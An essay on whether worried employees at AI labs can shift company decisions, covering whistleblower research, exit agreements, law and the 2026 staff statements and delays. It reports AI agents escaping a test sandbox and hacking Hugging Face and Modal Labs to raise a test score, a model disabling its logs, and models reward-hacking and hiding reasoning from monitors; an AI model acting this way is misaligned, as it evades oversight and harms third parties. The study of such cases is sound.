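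Telling people how many others share their view can change their behaviour without changing their opinion. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott showed this in an experiment with young married men in Riyadh (*Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020). The great majority privately thought that women should be free to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men agreed. The researchers told half of them the true figure. Of the men who were told, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of those who weren't. Months later, the wives of the men who were told were also more likely to have applied for a job.

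A visible count of supporters could have a similar effect in a lab. A doubter can see how many colleagues agree with her, and objecting becomes safer because a manager can't easily give 50 people a bad performance review for the same complaint. An anonymous poll, like the one in Andreoni's experiment with blue and green, shows how many people agree without asking anyone to take a risk. A list of names shows this too, and also makes objecting safer. Fifty names may therefore encourage a hesitant engineer more than 300 anonymous answers, since each name belongs to someone who was willing to be identified.

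About two thirds of the Saudi men who learned the true figure still didn't sign up, so they had other reasons for holding back. A count helps only if the concern really is common.

Employees may be influenced by hearing a colleague speak up, as well as by how many colleagues do so. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* used an experiment and repeated surveys of people at work. It found that seeing a coworker speak up inspired observers, who then spoke up more. This fits the critical-mass view, in which each objector makes the next one more likely. However, the research measured everyday suggestions and concerns, not opposition to a company's main product.

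### When everyone already knows

Other research suggests the opposite. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) found that employees are less willing to report a problem when they think their colleagues also know about it. The name comes from the bystander effect, in which witnesses to an emergency are less likely to help when others are present because each assumes someone else will.

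Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) summarises three studies in which people were less willing to raise problems that they saw as open secrets. The studies were a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, and experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. The result held in all three after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe and whether they thought that speaking up would make a difference. A problem that everyone in a lab knows about could therefore go unreported even if managers are open and act on what they hear.

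In the volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, each of *n* people gains *b* if at least one of them reports a problem, but anyone who reports it loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. Reporting gives a person *b* − *c* for certain, while staying silent gives her *b* unless all the others stay silent too. The two options are equally good when the chance that all the others stay silent is *c*/*b*. If everyone reasons the same way, each person therefore stays silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)), and the chance that nobody reports is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

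Suppose reporting the faulty logs does an engineer half as much harm as good. If only one engineer knows about them, that engineer will report them. If two know, there is a 25 per cent chance that neither will report them. If ten know, there is a 46 per cent chance that nobody will.

Real employees don't calculate like this, and the experiments measured only each person's willingness to speak. That willingness can fall a long way before the company becomes less likely to hear about a problem. If a lone engineer would report a problem 50 per cent of the time, and ten engineers would each independently report it only 6.7 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one report is the same.

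But this is a much bigger problem for the critical-mass view, which depends on many people speaking up. If ten engineers each have a 6.7 per cent chance of speaking up, the manager will hear from two or more of them only about 14 per cent of the time. If the manager hears any objection, it will usually come from one person, who looks like a lone sceptic although nine others share her concern. Hiring more people who notice the same problems won't necessarily produce more objections, and a manager who counts objections will underestimate how many people are worried.

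The two bodies of research conflict less than they seem to, because reporting a fact differs from making a demand. Once one engineer has told the manager that the model switches off its logs, a second report adds little, so the second engineer has a good excuse to stay silent. But even the hundredth person to say that the launch should wait may add some weight to that side. The bystander effect should therefore be strongest when employees have facts to report, and visible numbers should help most when they are making demands. Knowing that colleagues are aware of a problem also gives an employee a reason to leave the job of objecting to them, while seeing them object shows her that somebody will back her up.

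A lab can make a named person responsible for each kind of problem, so that nobody can assume someone else has reported it. Objectors can also assign responsibility among themselves. For example, ten engineers who have discussed the logs can agree that one of them will write the report and the other nine will add their names.

Discussing a concern only with coworkers may do no good. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) compared concerns that people took to a leader with concerns they told only to each other, using data from 801 employees in 93 credit-union departments and branches. Units did better when people spoke to the unit's leader, who could act on what they said, and worse when they spoke mostly to coworkers who had little power to change anything. The study doesn't prove that complaining to colleagues made units do worse, because people in a badly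 run unit have more to complain about and less reason to tell the boss. Talking to colleagues is also how a doubter finds out that she isn't alone. It probably helps objectors when it leads them to approach someone with authority together, and otherwise mainly relieves their feelings.

### What it used to cost to leave OpenAI

AI labs also had a formal way of keeping people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign put about $2 million at risk, which AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* gives as 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

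The secrecy made the agreement more effective than a ban on criticism alone. An employee who noticed that former colleagues never criticized OpenAI couldn't tell whether those colleagues were satisfied or bound by the agreement. Their silence looked like approval, so it could mislead current employees who had doubts.

When OpenAI stopped using the agreements, it said that it would not take back anyone's vested equity and that it was releasing former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. According to a forum post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 people, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. That means at least five were released, since former employees have no duty to announce it, but an employee deciding whether to speak can see only the public confirmations.

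In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them much, because it covers reports of lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

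The signatures are evidence of how hard it was to speak. Seven people gave their names, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at one of the two companies. The four signatories still at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Their colleagues could see how many current employees had signed but not which ones, so the letter offered little of the reassurance that comes from knowing an ally at work.

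### Shares that have not vested

Ending the exit agreements protected equity that people had already earned, but not unvested equity, which an employee receives only if she stays. Companies use unvested equity to keep staff, and it can discourage objections even without a gag clause, because an employee who loses her job loses the rest of her grant.

Suppose an engineer joined a lab with a $4 million equity grant that vests evenly over four years. After one year, $3 million is unvested. If objecting to a launch raises her chance of immediately losing her job by five percentage points, the expected cost is $150,000, not counting lost salary or the effect on her next job. That cost doubles if the company's value doubles, so the lab's success makes its staff more cautious even if its managers are as tolerant as before.

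The cost falls with every month she waits, so she has a reason to put off the argument until the next vesting date, which may be after the launch. If the company then gives her a new grant, she will have the same reason to wait the following year.

The effect on the threat to resign is similar. A resignation that costs the employee $3 million is more impressive than one that costs her nothing, but an executive who knows about the $3 million may doubt that she will resign. By contrast, some early employees have vested shares and could live on the proceeds, so they can afford to object and to leave. If wealth makes people bolder, a lab's longest-serving staff may be the people who can object most safely, and their departures would remove more dissent than a head count suggests.

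### What employees at AI companies report

There is little direct evidence about employees' willingness to speak up. The most striking figures come from a commercial survey by Movchan Agency, which *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October 2026. Of the AI workers who took part, 82 per cent said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing equity or vesting. Seventy-two per cent said they would support a pause on AI capabilities.

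If these figures were accurate for the labs, preference falsification would be the norm there. At least 54 per cent of respondents must both have kept quiet at some point and favour a pause, since 82 and 72 add up to 154. But "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of frontier labs, and worrying that a product demonstration exaggerates a model's accuracy is very different from worrying about loss of control. The 82 per cent also includes anyone who kept quiet once in three years, even if they spoke up at every other meeting. The survey is some evidence that silence is common and that money is one reason among several, but we can't use it to estimate what share of serious concerns go unreported at OpenAI or Anthropic.

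Interviews provide more direct evidence about the labs, though from fewer people. For its 2025 appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, the campaign spoke to current and former insiders at frontier companies, and many didn't know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", because asking how to report a problem suggests that you have one. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Such consequences are harder to prove than open retaliation, and they resemble the lower ratings that Burris found.

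Four companies told the Future of Life Institute, for its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that they protect employees who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. Such a policy counters the belief that one needs solid data to report, but only among employees who have read it. The Information reports that when AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

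Executives may not realise that employees are holding back. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at ordinary companies. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical behaviour by AI systems, while 90 per cent of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because seven in ten employees did not report feeling unsafe, but an executive who hears few complaints can easily mistake the others' silence for contentment.

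The survey of lab staff that AIWI designed with Coventry University, which includes questions about barriers to speaking up, may provide better evidence. To check that anonymous respondents really work at a lab, it also includes questions about trivial details that only insiders would know. But it will still cover only people willing to answer, and employees who are too nervous to discuss safety at work may also be too nervous to respond.

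### Firings and anonymous sources

Employees also learn from what happens to colleagues. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The three disputed this and said their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch (2026) and two co-authors who also support AI whistleblowers, adds that Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers, had been a contact for independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he was told the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

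Outsiders can't settle who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and safety staff can mishandle them like anyone else. But the effect on colleagues is the same either way. If they can't tell which disclosures are part of their job and which breach trust, cautious people will tell evaluators less than their instructions allow.

One way round this is to talk anonymously to a journalist. More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills (2026), anonymously or openly, for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. AIWI identified 16 cases in the year to February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously through the press, and six named cases spread over many years. All six named people had first tried to raise their concerns internally, and some change at the company followed each time. But AIWI picked these 22 cases from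 more than 70 it reviewed, so they don't give a success rate, and only some of the six named people worked on frontier AI.

Anonymity isn't guaranteed either. According to AIWI, insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen the information in leaked stories. Anonymity also makes it harder to build a group of dissenters, because a source can inform the public and even the executive while colleagues who share the concern still don't know they have an ally.

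### What the law protects in December 2026

The law mainly affects whether speaking up is safe. It protects some employees at AI labs, and how well it protects them depends on where they work, what their job is and whether the danger they report involves breaking a rule.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose work covers critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers, and breaches of SB 53 itself | In force since January 2026 |
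| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Public and private employees | Violations of any federal, state or local law | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 87 | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | Applies since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | People who work on AI | Legal violations, security weaknesses, and substantial and specific dangers | Bill in a Senate committee |

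SB 53 protects a report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not a disclosure to a newspaper. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, not proof. LawAI pointed out that it is unclear how many staff have jobs that qualify for protection. A tester who studies whether models evade monitoring would have a good case, while a salesperson who overhears the tester's findings probably would not.

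The salesperson still has some protection. LawAI notes in a separate commentary that California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a violation of any law, either to a government agency or within the company. She could therefore report the lab for breaking its published safety framework, which SB 53 forbids. But she could not rely on either law if the lab had followed every rule and the model was dangerous anyway. According to Sayidali and colleagues, states mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, with New York as the exception.

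Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* dates this protection from August 2026. It too depends on a breach. But the Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a lab that ignored a serious danger might be breaking the law, and an employee's report of that danger would then concern a breach. The larger problem is that most of the leading labs' researchers work in the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, also outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco would be unwise to rely on an EU directive for protection against being fired.

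The federal bill would close the gap for dangers that are not illegal by covering any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades and courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. A model that switches off its own logs might qualify well before anyone could show that it threatened more than 50 people. The bill would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration.

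The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has progressed slowly. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties, and it went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no step after that, and only one of the committee's 23 members as a co-sponsor. Twenty-two groups have asked the committee's chairman to back the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A draft of a broader law, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of the protections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track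 two AI safety bills. None of the federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The whistleblower bill that Newsroom America found on the House schedule for 30 November is a different one, about contractors.

Even under a good law, an employee has to show why the company punished her. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation, and that the employees who remain decide for themselves why their colleague was punished.

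Protection also doesn't compensate employees for unvested shares or a damaged reputation in a small industry. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and concluded that programmes would work better if they offered payment as well as protection and anonymous reporting. Paying whistleblowers would be harder in AI than in finance. The American securities regulator pays them a share of the penalties it collects, but a danger that breaks no law produces no penalty, so a payment for a warning about the logs would need another source of money.

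## What happened when many employees spoke together

Employees who sign a letter together share the risk of objecting. Google staff signed one in 2018 over Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google had started work on it in 2017, but many employees found out only in early 2018.

About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's Pentagon AI contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the next year, and within days it published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees, so just under 5 per cent had signed. That is about half the share needed to shift the majority in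 the best-known mathematical model.

The signatories had asked for one specific thing that Google could give up easily, since Maven was a small contract and had little to do with the company's main products. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google kept looking for other military work, and in December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons from its principles, less than seven years after adopting it.

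In early 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse as well. OpenAI nevertheless announced an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. It said the agreement respected both limits, and after criticism it added more explicit wording on surveillance. Staff pressure may have helped to get that wording, but it didn't get the labs to refuse together. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal after its clash with the Pentagon.

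In both disputes, a company that refused the work could expect someone else to take it. The same problem came up on a much larger scale that summer, when employees began to ask whether the whole industry should slow down.

### A break-in and a statement

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two models, one newly released and one an internal prototype, escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then used stolen credentials and further weaknesses to get into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

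OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* adds that the agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Since every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. Nolan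 counted more than 1,200 on 29 July, and by 19 September there were 1,386.

Those numbers are hard to turn into a share of each company's staff, because the website gives no totals by employer. Of the first 20 people it displayed, eight worked at Anthropic, four at OpenAI or its foundation, four at Google, three at Meta and one at a smaller company, Thinking Machines. The table makes a rough estimate by assuming that all 1,386 signatories divide in the same way. The last column gives the share of staff if every signatory had worked at that one company.

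| Company | Staff | Estimated signatories | Estimated share | Share if all worked there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,000 (November 2026) | 554 | 11% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 5,000 (assumed) | 277 | 6% | 28% |
| Meta | 79,000 (end of 2025) | 208 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Alphabet, including Google DeepMind | 190,000 (end of 2025) | 277 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The figure for Anthropic's staff, more than 5,000, comes from *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The company probably had fewer people in the summer, which would raise its shares a little. The estimate for Anthropic may be too high, since the first 20 names are mostly prominent people and five of the eight from Anthropic are co-founders.

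The choice of denominator matters even more. Most people at Alphabet and Meta don't work on frontier AI, so the share at Google DeepMind must be many times higher than 0.1 per cent. If 2,000 of Anthropic's 5,000 employees were researchers and engineers, and all 554 of its estimated signatories were among them, the signatories would make up 28 per cent of that group, compared with 11 per cent of all employees. Someone who believed in a 25 per cent threshold could therefore conclude that the signatories had passed it or had fallen far short, depending on whether they counted only researchers and engineers or the whole company.

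### Can a chief executive sign a protest?

The signatories didn't ask any lab to stop or change anything, and their leaders agreed with them. Dario Amodei signed, along with several other founders of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later rather than a pause now.

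Most of the signatures were therefore not safety dissent. Employees who signed the Maven letter asked Google to give up a contract, so the company had something to refuse. An executive who agrees with *Pacing the Frontier* only has to agree that the government should do more.

Some signatories went further. When the count stood at 1,171, the website carried 76 personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government got involved. He also gave the best argument for signing something so mild, which is that it helps establish common knowledge, so that people know others share the concern and know that those others know it too.

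A doubter at a lab could learn from the list that she wasn't alone, but not how far anyone on it would go. The four OpenAI employees who anonymously signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn thought they were taking a risk, whereas employees who signed in July 2026 were agreeing with their bosses. An ambitious Anthropic employee might even have thought it riskier not to sign. Some people could therefore have signed without being very worried, just as some worried people stay silent.

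Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the statement in a blog post at the start of September. The company noted that senior leaders and many employees had signed, and promised to explain in the coming weeks how it would contribute to the effort. Employees who thought nothing had followed could then point to that promise.

### One resignation and two people who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, objected much more directly. He had worked on the early stages of model training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

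According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the researcher thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide by themselves to develop this kind of technology. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to develop it first because they didn't trust anyone else to be as careful.

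Colleagues who stayed supported Coxon's warning, whereas people who resign with warnings usually have to rely on their own word. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

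Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also responded, in a personal capacity. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He said researchers could only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, but companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

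The two replies made Coxon harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee. They also weakened one argument for resigning, since Hubinger and Marks said much the same in public and kept their jobs. However, neither man demanded in his reply that Anthropic cancel a model.

Amodei published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), four days after Coxon resigned. He argued that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every lab with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

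About a week before Coxon resigned, Anthropic promised to say more about pacing, and it named the staff statement when it did so. The statement is therefore more likely than his resignation to have influenced Amodei's essay, though the resignation may have affected when the essay appeared or how strongly Amodei put things. Amodei gave two other reasons for the essay: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet.

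### The rebellion and the anonymous sources

On 2 October, Curi described what the article's title calls a grassroots rebellion, but its participants were a "small cadre" of researchers, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The main concession was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees also claimed some credit for OpenAI's growing willingness to work with state lawmakers. The company had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

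OpenAI disagreed about the cause, and told Curi that what it was seeing in its own technology ultimately drove its policy. People close to the companies added that executives were adapting to a political backlash, and had more to gain from shaping regulation than resisting it because they expected some regardless. OpenAI has reason to understate the employees' influence, which the employees have an obvious reason to overstate.

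The donation is the more convincing example, because researchers had criticised that group specifically and Brockman then stopped giving it money. But stopping did not require OpenAI to give up any models or revenue. The change on regulation was also uneven. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports a complaint from Alex Bores, a New York legislator, that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

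The rebels' influence also had limits. The day before the report appeared, OpenAI fired its three safety researchers. The firings would be surprising if the rebellion's power came from numbers, but less so if it came from individual researchers the company needed to keep, because OpenAI could tolerate those people and still dismiss others.

By late November the argument had moved to whether some models should be released at all. The insiders who spoke to Mills said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be solved, and others wanted their companies to stop training new models. The models were getting better at cheating to earn rewards in training. They also showed less of their reasoning, or gave misleading accounts of it, so monitors could see less of what the models were doing.

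Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. That seems to contradict Marks, who thought concern rose with seniority. Both could be right if executives worry a great deal about AI in general but less than their staff about the model in front of them. A chief executive can sincerely fear extinction and still think the next launch will be fine, and the belief about the launch is the one that matters to an objector.

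Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down even when doing so was costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed a model's training in order to improve security.

### Six weeks

Amodei gave the details on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to a credible concern that one had occurred. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

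Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that in recent months Anthropic had also taken dozens of engineers and researchers off its main capabilities work and given them jobs in security, safeguards or alignment. More than 100 others were moving, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

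One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was safety-washing. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another commenter thought someone inside the company would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover. That is somewhat reassuring, but the whistleblower would have to know the original schedule and be willing to reveal it. The reassignments are harder to fake, because more than 100 people would notice if their jobs hadn't changed.

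Even a completely genuine delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. They thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is low partly because research continues during the delay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes Amodei's footnote that smaller-scale work would let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay".

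The same forecasters thought the 14-day wait would do more than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI was speeding up its own development. They estimated that it would then push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait is shorter than the delay, but it would apply to each new model. An objector at Anthropic might therefore do better to defend the 14-day wait than to argue for extending the six-week delay to eight weeks.

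The six-week delay had other purposes, such as making the weights harder to steal, and the forecast doesn't measure whether it achieved them. Two or three days would be a poor result if the only aim were to slow AI down, but the delay could still have been quite worthwhile if the company spent it fixing a weakness that a thief would have used.

### What moved the companies

The labs faced pressure from employees, incidents, investors and politicians at about the same time, so no single explanation will cover everything they did. But the order of events rules out some explanations.

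| What the company did | When it became public | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training | July and August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests and some training | 1 September | Three incidents involving its own models |
| Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators | 12 September | The incidents, the staff statement and Coxon's resignation |
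| Brockman dropped the $25 million donation | End of September | Open criticism from researchers |
| Anthropic delayed its next model | 30 November | Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public |

Incidents explain the first two rows best. In both cases, the company stopped the kind of work that had just gone wrong. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier training environments. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. The engineers could return only after those teams met set conditions. The number of worried employees can't have changed much in those weeks, so it doesn't explain the timing of the pauses.

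The size of the protest explains little. The statement gained 252 signatures between 28 July and 19 September, and no company visibly changed course when the total passed a particular number. Amodei had signed by the first day, so he can't have been responding to the final count. But he may have known in advance that many of his staff agreed, which a comparison of dates wouldn't show.

Seniority is a better explanation for the November delay, because Amodei could order it and was already worried. But his concern can't explain the timing, since he has worked on AI risk since at least 2016. The faster progress he described in September might explain it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast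 as a year earlier. Constantin adds that weeks before the essay, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

Amodei said that no incident caused the delay, but this does not rule out an indirect effect. In September he had argued that every lab should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. A company that took this advice would raise its standards even without an incident of its own.

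A lab about to sell shares has reasons both to look responsible and to keep releasing products, so the share sale could have worked in either direction. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the essay came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut on 19 November. A company that expected investors to dislike a delay would want to announce it after the sale. If that was the worry, it was apparently unnecessary, since the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, though one day's trading can have many causes. The sale is better evidence about the timing of the announcement than about the decision to delay, which the company must have made before the training was due to begin in November.

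Rivals had made it easier to be cautious. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause on Astra days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own. Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay the day it came out. But agreeing publicly is easy, and the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, which suggests that it hadn't stopped doing what Amodei wanted to limit.

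Public attention is the hardest factor to separate from the employees' influence, because employees generated some of that attention. Coxon's resignation was reported around the world, and on the day of the share sale he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. If politicians then pressed the company to slow down, he would deserve part of the credit, even if no executive had listened to him while he worked there.

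Having many worried employees may do more to let an executive slow down once she wants to than to force her to, and none of these dates would reveal that effect. In 2023, OpenAI's directors lost because the staff wouldn't work under their decision. Anthropic's leaders could postpone a model and reassign senior researchers with much less fear of a revolt, since many of their employees already thought AI was moving too fast.

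At Anthropic, an executive ordered both the reassignments and the model delay, which also makes it harder to measure the effect of numbers. A researcher who compared labs in 2027 might find that those with more safety staff delayed more models, and conclude that the staff caused the delays even if executives had ordered both.

### A company full of worried people

Anthropic is the hardest case for the critical-mass view to explain. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks disagreed about whether to stay, but all three said its staff understood the danger. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reports, and the company warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If worried employees' influence jumps once a lab has enough of them, Anthropic should have passed that point at its founding, yet it still builds some of the most capable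 models in the world.

The number of worried employees at Anthropic seems to have affected how the company builds AI much more than whether it builds AI at all. Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety work and gave outside evaluators access like an employee's. Those are large concessions compared with anything the safety staff at OpenAI got in 2024, and a defender of critical mass could cite them as evidence that Anthropic behaves differently.

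Defenders of the critical-mass view could also point to Anthropic's growth. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it expanded. Anthropic may have had a critical mass when it was small and lost it while hiring thousands of people. Marks's remark counts against this explanation, because the people who stayed and rose to the top are supposedly the most concerned. If dilution were the main problem, the company would be most cautious where the old staff are most common, presumably among its leaders, but those leaders chose to stay at the frontier.

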